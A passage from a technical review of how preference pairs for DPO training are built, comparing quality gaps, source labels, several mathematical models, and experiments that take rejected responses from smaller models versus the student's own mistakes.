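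Their mathematical argument is weaker. It puts the difference between two reward-model scores into the logistic function in DPO's loss, but that function takes DPO's implicit reward margin, which starts at zero however much the two responses differ in quality. The result also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. In one of their examples, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.004. By their formula, the scores of the best and worst of 200 responses would differ by about 0.03, and the pair would keep almost its full starting weight. With another reward model, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3.7, the difference would be about 24 and the weight would be practically zero.

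Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, make a similar argument about poorly written instructions. They sampled 16 responses to each instruction from Llama-3-8B and scored them with a reward model. For clear instructions, the best response averaged 0.150 and the worst 0.092. For poor instructions, the averages were 0.128 and 0.063. Poor instructions gave a slightly wider gap, but both the best and worst responses scored lower.

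The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite weak instructions before generating new pairs. This raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO from 11.9 to 18.8. Both the chosen and rejected responses improved, so we can't conclude from the gain that easy pairs were the problem. Filtering the original data by reward lowered the win rate to 9.0. Removing very bad responses should have helped if they were doing serious harm, but the filtering also left less data.

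Lee and colleagues state that their explanation assumes a link between reward-model scores and the margins that develop during DPO. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak link. Some pairs with large positive DPO margins had strongly negative gaps under the external reward model, but margins from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models agreed closely with each other. A wide quality gap therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a pair will be easy for the student model.

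### How both findings can be true

Advice to use wide gaps usually refers to quality as scored by a judge or reward model, while advice to avoid easy pairs refers to the student's own reward margin. A pair can have a wide quality gap and a small margin if the student hasn't yet learned the difference.

In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) subtracted the size of the student's margin from the size of the reward model's gap and used the result to select the top 40% of pairs from existing datasets. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B students trained on these pairs did better than students trained on pairs selected by either measure alone.

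The margin changes during training, so the best pairs change too. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, ranked 4,134 pairs of mathematical answers by how useful each pair was to a small Qwen model at different stages of training. The correlation between early and late rankings was below 0.5. Fixing the quality gap in advance therefore can't keep every pair useful throughout training.

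Wu and colleagues give the highest priority to pairs on which the student strongly prefers the rejected response, treating them as errors to correct, whereas Huang and colleagues give these pairs a low priority because the label may be wrong. In one of their examples, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the student favoured the correct one by 5.5. Huang and colleagues' method subtracts the size of the second difference from the first, which gives a score of only 0.7, so it would probably leave the pair out.

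Prioritising the student's apparent errors makes sense when someone has checked the answers, as in the mathematical data. It is riskier when labels are inferred from the source of each response, because if a fifth of the labels are wrong, the student may be right in many of the cases counted as mistakes.

The main experiments on the quality gap also differ too much in design for their results to share one scale:

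| Study | Who wrote the responses | How the researchers measured the gap | What they tested | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Two Qwen models | GPT-4o's average scores, from 1 to 5 | 11 general benchmarks | Gains up to about 0.55, then level |
| *Decomposing the Delta* | s1-3B and a stronger model | Ratings of reasoning, from 1 to 5 | Mathematics, science and programming | Little change in mathematics, steady gains elsewhere |
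| Xiao and colleagues | The student | Standard deviations of reward scores for one prompt | General helpfulness | Gains, then a decline at the extreme |

There is no known way to convert a gap of 0.55 in GPT-4o's scores into standard deviations of a reward model's scores. Even the two five-point scales measure different qualities. In the reasoning experiment, almost every judged gap was wider than 0.55. If a similar limit applies to those ratings, the gaps for all six chosen models exceeded it, which could also help explain why mathematics scores barely changed.

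The experiments also produced wide quality gaps in different ways. Using a weaker model lowers the average quality of the rejected responses, but most of them are still ordinary attempts at the task. Picking the worst of 200 responses selects a rare failure for every prompt. A student could therefore keep benefiting from a weaker model's responses even if it learns less from the worst of its own.

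The two studies also used different training settings. Geng and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by response length and used β values between 5 and 10, while Xiao and colleagues used standard DPO with β at 0.01 or 0.1. These choices affect how quickly the reward margin grows, and so how soon an easy pair stops contributing to training.

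## What the mathematical models predict and assume

In a mathematical model, researchers can set the quality gap exactly and calculate its effects, but the model's assumptions may not hold in real training. Four such models cover how often source labels are right, when weak teachers can improve a stronger student, how well an irrelevant habit predicts the label, and how rejected responses from different sources steer training.

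### How often a source label is correct

Yang and colleagues represent the quality of each response as a single number. For each prompt, response quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around an average, with a standard deviation of 1. Let s be the distance between the averages for the positive and negative prompts.

The variances of two independent responses add up, so the quality difference within a pair follows a bell curve with mean s and variance 2. The source label is correct when that difference is above zero. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of this is

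$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This gives 0.76 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 3.

For comparison, suppose a judge labels two responses to the same prompt and perceives the quality of each with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. It picks the wrong response only if its errors favour the worse one and outweigh the true difference. The errors favour the worse response half the time, and they exceed the true difference half the time because both follow the same bell curve. The judge is therefore wrong in a quarter of cases, which gives it an accuracy of 75%. Source labels are more accurate than the judge once the prompts are more than about 0.95 apart.

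| Labelling method | Correct labels | Pairs that are near-ties | Correct labels on near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, one prompt | 75% | 11.2% | 52.8% |
| Source, distance 1 | 76% | 8.8% | 52.5% |
| Source, distance 2 | 92% | 4.2% | 55.0% |
| Source, distance 3 | 98% | 1.2% | 57.4% |

A near-tie here is a pair whose two responses differ by at most 0.2. Yang and colleagues simulated 100 million pairs and found that, at distance 3, source labels were right on 0.574 of the near-ties, compared with 0.528 for the judge. The label carries some information even when the responses are almost equal because the chosen response is far ahead in the average pair at distance 3, so a lead of 0.1 is less unusual than a deficit of 0.1. Under the bell curve, the lead is e^0.3, or 1.35, times as common as the deficit, and 1.35 divided by 2.35 is 0.574.

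Few pairs benefit from this advantage. At distance 3, only about 120 of every 10,000 pairs are near-ties, and most of the rest are easy.

### Prompt strength as a control on the gap

Yang and colleagues advise weakening the contrast between the prompts as models improve. They expect larger models' responses to vary less around their average, and label accuracy depends on the distance between the prompts relative to that variation. If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, a distance of 1 has the same effect as a distance of 2 did before. Accuracy rises from 76% to 92%, and more of the pairs become easy. Halving the distance would reverse both changes.

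Their check of RLCD's labels with a separate reward model partly supports this. From the agreement rates, the formula gives distances of 0.14 for harmlessness and 0.66 for helpfulness with LLaMA-7B, and 0.36 and 0.91 with LLaMA-30B, so the same prompts separated the larger model's responses more.

All four distances, however, are below 1, far below the 3 in the near-tie example. Mistakes by the reward model probably make the distances look smaller than they were. Even so, weaker prompts would have added wrong labels to data that already had many. The advice makes more sense for a model that follows a negative prompt so reliably that label errors are rare.

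The model also doesn't explain why source labels did so well compared with LLaMA-7B as a judge. At the implied distances, a judge with the assumed errors would have been more accurate than the source labels. The real judge did worse than chance on harmlessness, which random errors alone can't explain, so it must have been biased as well as noisy. Yang and colleagues suggest that their analysis explains why relabelling RLCD's responses with the judge worked badly, but in the model, relabelling at distance 3 lowers accuracy only from 98% to about 94%.

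*Just Say What You Want* (2024) describes a simple way to weaken a prompt by an adjustable amount. The student writes both responses. The positive prompt asks for an answer that deserves 10 out of 10, and the negative prompt asks for a good answer that deserves a lower score, chosen by the developer. Changing that score changes the strength of the prompt without changing the rest of its wording.

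A model asked for a 6 may write much the same answer as when asked for an 8, because the requested score is only an instruction. A developer could calibrate the setting by generating sample answers at each score and having a reliable judge compare them with the 10-out-of-10 answers. If the judge prefers the 10-out-of-10 answer 76% of the time, the formula puts the two prompts about one standard deviation apart. A rate of 92% would put them about two apart.

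This calibration covers only quality. A request for a 6 might also produce shorter or plainer answers, and a model with a single scale cannot represent these side effects. The calibration also predicts only the label, not what a student learns from the pair.

### How two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues studied learning in a much simpler setting than language. Their student and its two teachers are logistic regression models that sort points into two classes. Each point is a list of n random numbers, and each model is an arrow in the same n-dimensional space. A model puts a point in class 1 if it lies on the side the arrow points toward, and in class 0 otherwise. One arrow, the truth, classifies every point correctly.

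A model's alignment, α, is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the truth. Its accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π. For example, a student with an alignment of 0.7 has an accuracy of 74.7%. A chosen teacher with an alignment of 0.4 has an accuracy of 63.1%, and a rejected teacher with an alignment of 0.2 has an accuracy of 56.4%, so both teachers are worse than the student.

For each point, training makes the chosen teacher's answer more likely and the rejected teacher's answer less likely. These effects cancel when the teachers agree, so the student changes only when they disagree, moving towards the chosen teacher's answer. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction of the chosen teacher's vector minus the rejected teacher's, with both vectors scaled to length 1.

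Each teacher's vector has a component along the truth and an error at right angles to it. The chosen teacher has a component of 0.4 and an error of length 0.92, while the rejected teacher has a component of 0.2 and an error of length 0.98. Subtracting the rejected teacher's vector from the chosen teacher's leaves a component of 0.2 in the direction of the truth. A student that only imitated the chosen teacher would drift towards an alignment of 0.4, and the subtraction removes the part of the signal that would keep the student from exceeding that level.

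The labels in this example are poor. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 47% of points, and the chosen teacher is right on only 57% of those. The student can still improve because the correct labels all push it towards the truth, while the mistakes push it in a direction largely unrelated to its own weaknesses.

### When shared errors outweigh the signal

The teachers' errors don't vanish when one arrow is subtracted from the other. Geng and colleagues prove that training can improve the student if

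$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle$$

Here α₀, α_c and α_r are the alignments of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher, and e₀, e_c and e_r are their errors. The left side is the useful signal. The angle brackets measure how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error.

In the example, the signal is 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.102. Dividing by the student's alignment of 0.7 gives the most overlap the student can tolerate, about 0.146. A better student can tolerate less overlap. At an alignment of 0.95, the same two teachers provide a signal of only 0.0195.

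Training strengthens errors that the student shares with the chosen teacher and moves the student away from errors it shares with the rejected teacher. In the example, if the rejected teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, a correlation of 0.22 between the student's errors and the chosen teacher's is enough to violate the condition. Errors that both teachers share largely cancel, which is a reason to take both from one model family, since they are then more likely to have the same errors.

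High dimension helps because two random arrows are almost at right angles when there are many dimensions. In n dimensions, the typical overlap between two arrows of length 1 is about 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three dimensions and 0.03 for 1,250. The signal doesn't shrink as n grows. Geng and colleagues calculate how many dimensions guarantee that at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs meet the condition. For alignments of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, their formula gives about 1,250. This bound is cautious, and a normal approximation suggests that about 70 would be enough.

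The theorem's result about most teacher pairs depends on drawing the teachers at random. Language models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, so their errors don't point in random directions even though the models have billions of parameters.

### How much the student can gain

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but in this example it is very small if the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's. In that case, as training moves the student along the difference between the teachers, its accuracy rises from 74.7% to a peak of 74.9%. With about twice as much training as it takes to reach the peak, accuracy returns to 74.7%. If training continues indefinitely, accuracy falls to 54.7%, below that of either teacher, because the student copies the difference between the teachers' errors.

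Geng and colleagues call the useful stretch of training a sweet spot. The student can overshoot it especially easily in their model because they left out the logistic function in DPO's loss. Each pair therefore keeps its full influence, and the student keeps changing until training ends.

The quality of the teachers also affects the result, even when the gap between them is the same. Teachers with alignments of 0.9 and 0.7 provide the same signal as teachers with 0.4 and 0.2 but have smaller errors, so the student's best possible gain is about 0.5 percentage points instead of about 0.2. *AIR* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, using sets of pairs with similar score differences but different absolute scores. Training with DPO on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher overall than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less.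 A model that used only the difference between two scores would not predict this effect.

Other results from language models contradict the theorem's predictions. In the theorem, a wider gap always allows a larger gain, but the gains levelled off in Geng and colleagues' own experiments. The theorem also predicts that strong teachers are safer than weak ones, yet preferring Qwen 72B's responses to those of the 32B model made the student worse and lowered the probabilities of both. The theorem can't represent this likelihood displacement because it assumes only two possible answers, so lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other.

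### How habits become shortcut features

Curci and colleagues start from differences between two models that are unrelated to quality. Suppose the model that writes every chosen response uses bullet points in 80% of its answers, and the model that writes every rejected response uses them in 30%. If the two models use bullet points independently, someone who picked the response with bullet points, and tossed a coin when both or neither had them, would pick the chosen response 75% of the time.

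| Bullet points in | Share of pairs | Share guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 56% |
| Rejected response only | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 0% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 75% |

In general, if the two models show a feature at rates p_c and p_r, the accuracy of this guess is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

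Curci and colleagues assume that the models write their responses independently, but the result holds without this assumption. If both models tend to use bullet points on the same prompts, ties become more common and the overall accuracy stays at 75%.

A larger dataset doesn't remove the shortcut either. The two models determine the rates, so collecting more data from them only gives the student more examples of the same shortcut.

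Overall rates can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of mathematical answers and 30% of programming answers, and the rejected model does the reverse. In a dataset split evenly between the two subjects, both models use them 55% of the time. But a rule that favors bullet points in mathematics and disfavors them in programming would still identify the chosen response 75% of the time. A student can learn this rule because it can easily tell the two subjects apart.

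Shortcuts are also more predictive in combination. Three unrelated features, each present in 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, would together identify the chosen response about 90% of the time. A student could then fit most of the training data without learning anything about quality.

The calculation shows how well a feature predicts the label, but not whether a student would learn it, how quickly, or whether learning it would do any harm. A student that learns to use more bullet points, for example, may solve just as many problems as before.

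### When pooling removes a shortcut

In pooled data, the pair of models changes from one prompt to the next. The same formula applies, but it uses the average difference in rates across all pairs instead of the difference for a single pair. If the model that uses more bullet points writes the chosen response half the time, the differences cancel and the guess is no better than chance. If it writes the chosen response in 70% of the pairs, the average difference is 20 percentage points and the accuracy is 60%.

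The differences cancel completely only if roles depend on quality alone and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. If better models generally write longer answers, chosen responses will be longer however many models are in the pool. The models must also swap roles within each subject. A model that writes chosen responses in mathematics and rejected ones in programming still leaves a shortcut in both subjects.

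The pools that Curci and colleagues built without a judge only partly meet these conditions. In the smaller one, three models wrote all the chosen responses and four others wrote all the rejected ones, so no model wrote both kinds. Differences between the models' habits can cancel out in such a pool only if they happen to run in opposite directions in different pairs.

The larger pool had nine models in three tiers, ranked by benchmark scores. The top tier wrote only chosen responses, the bottom tier wrote only rejected ones, and the middle tier wrote both. If the top tier uses bullet points 80% of the time and the bottom tier 30%, the middle tier's rate cancels out and the average difference is two thirds of 50 points, or about 33. Bullet points would identify the chosen response 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a single pair of models from the top and bottom tiers. Adding models weakens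 this kind of shortcut but won't remove it as long as the same models' responses are always chosen.

### Unrelated errors and repeated habits

Geng and colleagues' theorem suggests that most pairs of unequal models can improve a student, while Curci and colleagues' propositions suggest that a student learns irrelevant habits from any fixed pair. The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the theorem's worked example, about 98% of the squared length of the difference between the teachers is error, and only 2% points towards the truth. Because the two teachers are fixed, that error repeats throughout the data, as a preference for bullet points does. More data doesn't remove it in either mathematical model.

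Geng and colleagues differ from Curci and colleagues on how the repeated difference affects the student. Geng and colleagues assume that the difference is unrelated to the student's existing errors and that no direction is easier to learn than any other. Under those assumptions, the difference does little damage early in training. The differences that Curci and colleagues describe are systematic, and some may match the student's faults. If the student already writes too much and the chosen model is wordier than the rejected one, the overlap in the theorem's condition is positive, and adding dimensions won't remove it. Length and formatting are also easy to detect, so a student may learn them before it learns anything about correct reasoning.

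The theorem's equations also support pooling. If ten pairs of teachers have the same alignments but unrelated errors, averaging their differences keeps the full signal and cuts the squared length of the error to a tenth. The student's best possible accuracy rises from 74.9% to 76.3%, and with a hundred pairs it reaches 83.7%. This gain depends on the errors being unrelated, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every stronger teacher makes and every weaker one avoids.

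### Scoring a source of rejected responses

Cai and colleagues keep the prompts, the chosen responses and the reference model fixed, and ask which rejected responses would improve the student most. Their model is a simplified form of DPO. It describes each response by a list of numerical features, and training adjusts how much the student favours each feature. For one pair, a training step changes these preferences by

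$$\eta \beta \, \sigma(-m)\,(\phi_c - \phi_r)$$

Here η is the learning rate, m is the reward margin, and φ_c and φ_r are the features of the chosen and rejected responses. Any feature that both responses share cancels, so the student learns nothing about it from the pair. This version keeps DPO's weight σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin grows, while Geng and colleagues' version does not.

For a real network, the features measure how sensitive a response's log-probability is to each parameter before DPO begins. Treating them as fixed is a good approximation at the start of training, but it gets worse as the network changes.

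For example, the student might have to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, which the chosen response does correctly. The rejected response could be code that returns the smallest number, code that returns the largest number but never anything below zero (so it gives 0 for the list [−3, −1]), or neutral text unrelated to the task. The first feature records whether the code picks the largest number (1) or the smallest (−1), and the second records whether it adds the mistaken limit at zero.

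| Response | Features | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: largest number | (1, 0) | – |
| Rejected: smallest number | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Rejected: largest number, but at least zero | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Rejected: neutral text | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Rejecting a response that picks the smallest number trains the student twice as strongly to pick the largest as rejecting neutral text does. Rejecting the near miss trains it only to drop the limit at zero, because the chosen and rejected responses both pick the largest number.

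Which rejected responses help more depends on the model being trained. Cai and colleagues represent this dependence with a unit vector, which points in the direction where a small change to the model would raise task success fastest. They then give each rejected response a transfer score, which measures how much further the first training step moves the model in that direction with that response than with a comparison response.

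Suppose the comparison is neutral text and the direction is (0.8, −0.6), so the student mainly needs to learn to pick the largest number. The smallest-number response scores 0.8 and the near miss scores −0.2. The near miss still helps, but less than neutral text would. For a student that rarely picks the wrong number but often adds the limit, the direction might be (0.28, −0.96). The smallest-number response then scores 0.28 and the near miss scores 0.68, so the near miss is the better choice.

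### Transfer mass and adverse share

A source of rejected responses produces a mixture of good (positive) and bad (negative) scores, which Cai and colleagues summarise with two numbers. The transfer mass, a, is the average absolute value of the scores. The adverse share, c, is the fraction of that mass that comes from negative scores. The net transfer is a(1 − 2c).

For the student with direction (0.8, −0.6), if three quarters of a source's rejected responses return the smallest number and the rest are near misses, the source has a transfer mass of 0.65, an adverse share of 8% and a net transfer of 0.55. If the proportions are reversed, the transfer mass is 0.35, the adverse share is 43% and the net transfer is 0.05. To achieve the same net transfer as a source with no adverse share, a source with an adverse share of 25% needs twice the transfer mass, and one with 40% needs five times as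 much.

Cai and colleagues prove that a source with positive net transfer produces a better student than the comparison source if training is short enough. The guaranteed benefit grows in proportion to the total amount of training, but the allowance for error grows with the square of that amount. The bound is also loose, because it subtracts the full allowance even when a source is compared with itself and the true difference is zero.

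This model captures an effect of formatting habits that the earlier ones miss. A habit that has no effect on task success adds nothing to the transfer score, however well it predicts the label, but it can still waste the pair. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses differ ten times as much in formatting as in a useful feature. When the student trains on that pair, formatting accounts for about 99% of the growth in the reward margin. Once the margin reaches 4, the pair has lost almost all its influence on training, and the student has learned very little about the useful feature.

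The model predicts three effects of changing the source of rejected responses. Mixing two sources should give a net transfer between those of the two sources, weighted by each one's share of the mixture. Pairing rejected responses with different prompts should preserve any benefit from the text itself, such as its resemblance to code. Choosing responses with a lower reference likelihood should help if the more likely ones are near misses that offer less useful contrast, which is an assumption that the mathematics doesn't establish.

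Cai and colleagues say that the transfer mass and adverse share of a real dataset can't be observed directly, because both depend on the direction that would most improve the student. Researchers therefore can't use the model to rank two sources before training. If one source then produces a better student, they can always attribute the result to higher net transfer. A fairer test is to change a source in a way that should raise or lower its net transfer and check whether the student's results change as predicted.

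## Experiments that change only the rejected response

The direct way to find out which source of rejected responses helps a student most is to train the same student several times on the same prompts and chosen responses, changing only the rejected ones.

Many developers would expect the student's own mistakes to work best as rejected responses, since they show what it gets wrong. *SODA* (2026), a method for teaching a student from a stronger model's answers, relies on this idea. It pairs those answers with ones the student wrote before training, so that each pair reflects what makes the stronger model better than this particular student.

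Cai and colleagues kept SODA's two training stages but tried smaller models as the source of rejected responses.

### Smaller models against the student's own mistakes

The students were four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then trained it with DPO on another 24,248 problems. GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, and the researchers ran the code to confirm it worked. Every rejected response had to fail at least one test, so the labels were correct regardless of which model wrote it.

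One kind of self-reject came from the original Qwen model, before it learned from GPT-4o, and the other came from the fine-tuned student, which was also the reference model for DPO. The remaining rejected responses came from ordinary Qwen2.5 models smaller than the student. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, over four attempts at each of 5,000 new problems.

| Source of rejected responses | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student | 72B student |
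|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 58.5 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 57.4 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 57.7 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 7B | – | 61.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen 14B | – | – | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 32B | – | – | – | 66.7 |
| Student before fine-tuning | 54.6 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| Student after fine-tuning | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |

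All 18 combinations with a smaller model beat both kinds of self-reject by at least 0.8 points. Using the fine-tuned student's own answers, which most closely reflect its current mistakes, gave the worst result at every size. For the 7B and 14B students, preference training with either kind of self-reject lowered the score.

Smaller models from a different family also worked. Cai and colleagues paired three small Llama models with the three larger students, and all nine combinations beat the self-rejects on code. On four other programming tests combined, 16 of the 18 Qwen combinations beat both kinds of self-reject. The exceptions were the 32B student with rejected responses from the 0.5B and 1.5B models.

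The size of the lead depends on how one measures success. These are the 14B student's results with two of the sources:

| Measure | Rejected responses from Qwen 3B | Rejected responses from the fine-tuned student |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, always taking the likeliest token | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| Average of four sampled attempts | 62.6 | 58.2 |
| At least one success in four | 74.0 | 73.7 |

The two versions of the student could solve nearly the same share of problems, but the one trained against its own answers solved them less reliably. This may be because DPO lowered the probability of the code that version wrote most often, which made its sampled answers more erratic.

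The mathematical results are less uniform. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the chosen responses, and an automatic checker confirmed that every rejected answer was wrong. On MATH-500, rejected responses from smaller Qwen models led to higher scores than both kinds of self-reject in 11 of 14 combinations. The three exceptions all involved the 72B student, and the gap was 0.3 points or less.

The count was also 11 of 14 on AIME competition problems, but those scores are noisy because they come from only 60 problems. The 7B student scored 22.9% with rejected responses from the 1.5B model and 11.7% with those from the 3B model.

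### What the rejected responses cost

Cai and colleagues estimated the compute needed to generate rejected responses by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens it read and wrote. By this measure, the smaller models used between 0.9% and 50.1% as much compute as the original model at the student's size. The lowest figure is for the 0.5B model with the 72B student.

The measured saving in running time was smaller than estimated. Writing eight answers to each of the 24,248 prompts took the 14B model 2.37 H100 GPU-hours. The 0.5B model took 1.22, about half as long, although it was estimated to need only 4.1% as much compute. It also wrote much longer answers, averaging 467 tokens compared with 240 to 305 for the other Qwen models. The 1.5B model was the fastest, at 0.53 GPU-hours.

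The estimate counts only the wrong answers that went into the training data. A stronger model solves more of the problems, so it may need more attempts to produce a wrong answer, and the real saving could be larger. At this scale, though, a developer with a 14B student would save only an hour or two of processor time, so the better results are a stronger reason to use a smaller model.

### Mixing the two sources

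To check that the source caused the difference, Cai and colleagues randomly chose whether each prompt's rejected response came from Llama-3.2-1B or the original 14B model.

| Share from Llama-3.2-1B | 14B student's score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59.73 |
| 25% | 61.58 |
| 50% | 62.04 |
| 75% | 62.67 |
| 100% | 63.28 |

The score also rose at every step when Qwen 3B replaced the Llama model, from 59.58 to 62.63. The 72B student scored 65.85 with only self-rejects, 66.69 with an equal mixture of self-rejects and 7B rejects, and 67.53 with only 7B rejects.

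The researchers report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so a difference of a few tenths of a point in any one comparison could be due to chance. A steady rise with two different small models is harder to attribute to chance.

In line with their mathematical model, mixtures scored between the two pure sources, but scores did not rise evenly with the share of Llama responses. Raising that share from zero to a quarter brought just over half of the total gain.

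### What a rejected response needs to contain

A small model's wrong program could help simply because DPO needs some text to make less likely, because the program is code, or because it shows a particular mistake on the given problem. Cai and colleagues used four controls to distinguish these explanations. For each student, they started with a small model that had worked well as the source of rejected responses: 0.5B for the 7B student, 3B for the 14B student, and 7B for the two largest students.

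| Rejected response | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student | 72B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only more imitation of the chosen responses | 56.30 | 60.89 | 64.50 | 65.00 |
| Gibberish of equal length | 57.37 | 60.92 | 64.52 | 65.24 |
| Wrong code from another prompt | 58.65 | 61.97 | 65.25 | 66.36 |
| Code from another prompt, tokens shuffled | 57.90 | 61.65 | 65.20 | 65.69 |
| Wrong code for the same prompt | 58.53 | 62.63 | 65.53 | 67.53 |

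In the **more imitation** comparison, the student continues supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses from the preference data. Pairing those responses with rejected responses from a small model did better by 1.0 to 2.5 points, so the gain did not come only from training on more good answers.

The **gibberish** condition again uses DPO and a rejected response, but the response contains no programming content. It added 1.07 points for the 7B student and at most 0.24 for the others. DPO lowered the probability of gibberish more than that of any real code in these trials, yet the student learned little from it, an example of the fading-weight problem.

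**Moving the code to another prompt** keeps real programs but breaks their connection to the problem. The researchers renamed each program's main function to suit the new prompt and kept only programs that failed at least one of its tests. A student would hardly ever answer the new problem this way, yet the moved code still beat gibberish by 0.73 to 1.28 points. This was all of the matched code's advantage over gibberish for the 7B student, 61% for the 14B student, 72% for the 32B student, and about half for the 72B student.

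Shuffling the tokens of the moved code produces text that doesn't work as a program or contain a recognisable mistake, but it still beat gibberish by 0.45 to 0.73 points. For the 14B student, the researchers also scrambled programs in a way that kept them valid Python. That version scored 61.84, between the shuffled and the intact code.

Pairing the code with its original prompts again added 1.17 points for the 72B student, 0.66 for the 14B student and 0.28 for the 32B student, and slightly lowered the 7B student's score. Realistic mistakes on the same problem therefore seem to help larger students, but text that merely looks like a weak model's code provides much of the benefit.

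It isn't clear what a student learns from shuffled tokens. The tokens may preserve some of the small model's style, such as its variable names or the functions it uses most, which differ from GPT-4o's. But the scores come from running the student's programs, so a change in style alone would not raise them.

In seven of the eight cases, self-rejects produced a worse student than gibberish did. For the 14B student, small-model rejects beat self-rejects by 3.1 points, but about 1.3 points of that lead came from avoiding the harm done by self-rejects, and only 1.7 were an improvement over gibberish.

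### Likely and unlikely mistakes

Reference likelihood, the per-token probability of a response under the reference model, roughly measures how much a rejected response resembles the student's own writing. For the 14B student, the typical token had a probability of about 92% in rejected responses from the fine-tuned student itself, 80% in those from the original model and 68% in those from the 0.5B model.

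Students tended to score higher when the source's rejected responses were less likely under the reference model. The correlation between this likelihood and the final score ranged from −0.75 for the 32B student to −0.97 for the 7B student, though each correlation is based on only five to eight sources. In one clear exception, the 14B student scored two points higher with the 7B model's rejected responses than with the original 14B model's, even though the 7B model's were slightly more likely.

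To test the effect more directly, Cai and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from each source. They built three datasets, one favouring unlikely answers, one picking at random and one favouring likely answers. They kept a prompt only if its three rejected responses passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by no more than 32 tokens. This left 20,136 prompts, the same for every source. These are the 14B student's scores:

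| Source of rejected responses | Unlikely answers | Random answers | Likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| Original 14B model | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

Unlikely rejected answers led to better results than likely ones for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points. Both kinds passed the same share of tests, so the difference doesn't come from unlikely programs being more broken.

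Reference likelihood still explains only a small part of the small models' advantage. The unlikely self-rejects and the random 3B rejects had the same average log-probability per token, −0.363, but the student trained on the 3B rejects scored almost three points higher. Something else about the 14B model's own mistakes made them poor training material.

The researchers examined the size of the training updates, the reward margins and the probabilities of the chosen responses, but none of these reliably separated the good sources of rejected responses from the bad. On a fixed set of 512 prompts, the chosen response became less probable in more than 87% of pairs with every source they checked. This drop, called likelihood displacement, was therefore widespread even when training went well.

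Less likely rejected responses can't always be better. Gibberish is presumably far less likely than any working program, and the larger students learned almost nothing from it. Useful rejected responses seem to be code that a programmer might write but the student usually wouldn't.

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* recommends the opposite choice. The researchers reused answers saved during a teacher model's reinforcement learning, pairing the teacher's most likely correct answer with its most likely incorrect one. Student models usually ranked the answers much as the teacher did. After DPO, MATH-500 scores were on average 1.7 points higher with these pairs than with random pairs.

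But it also made the chosen responses more likely, which may be what helped. DPO failed on Gemma-2-2B, the student that assigned the lowest probability to the chosen responses, and the model scored only 4.3%. With supervised fine-tuning first, it reached 17.1%. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned every student this way before DPO.

### The argument that chosen responses matter most

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines how well DPO works, and that the quality of the rejected one often matters little. Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose that π_c and π_r describe how often each answer appears as a chosen and as a rejected response to a prompt, and that the two are drawn independently. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

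$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They point out that two sources of rejected responses might differ only on answers that almost never appear as chosen responses. Both sources would give those answers a small ratio, so the trained models could be similar.

The formula doesn't show that this is the usual case. In it, halving how often an answer is rejected has the same effect as doubling how often it is chosen. With β at 0.1, either change multiplies the answer's weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

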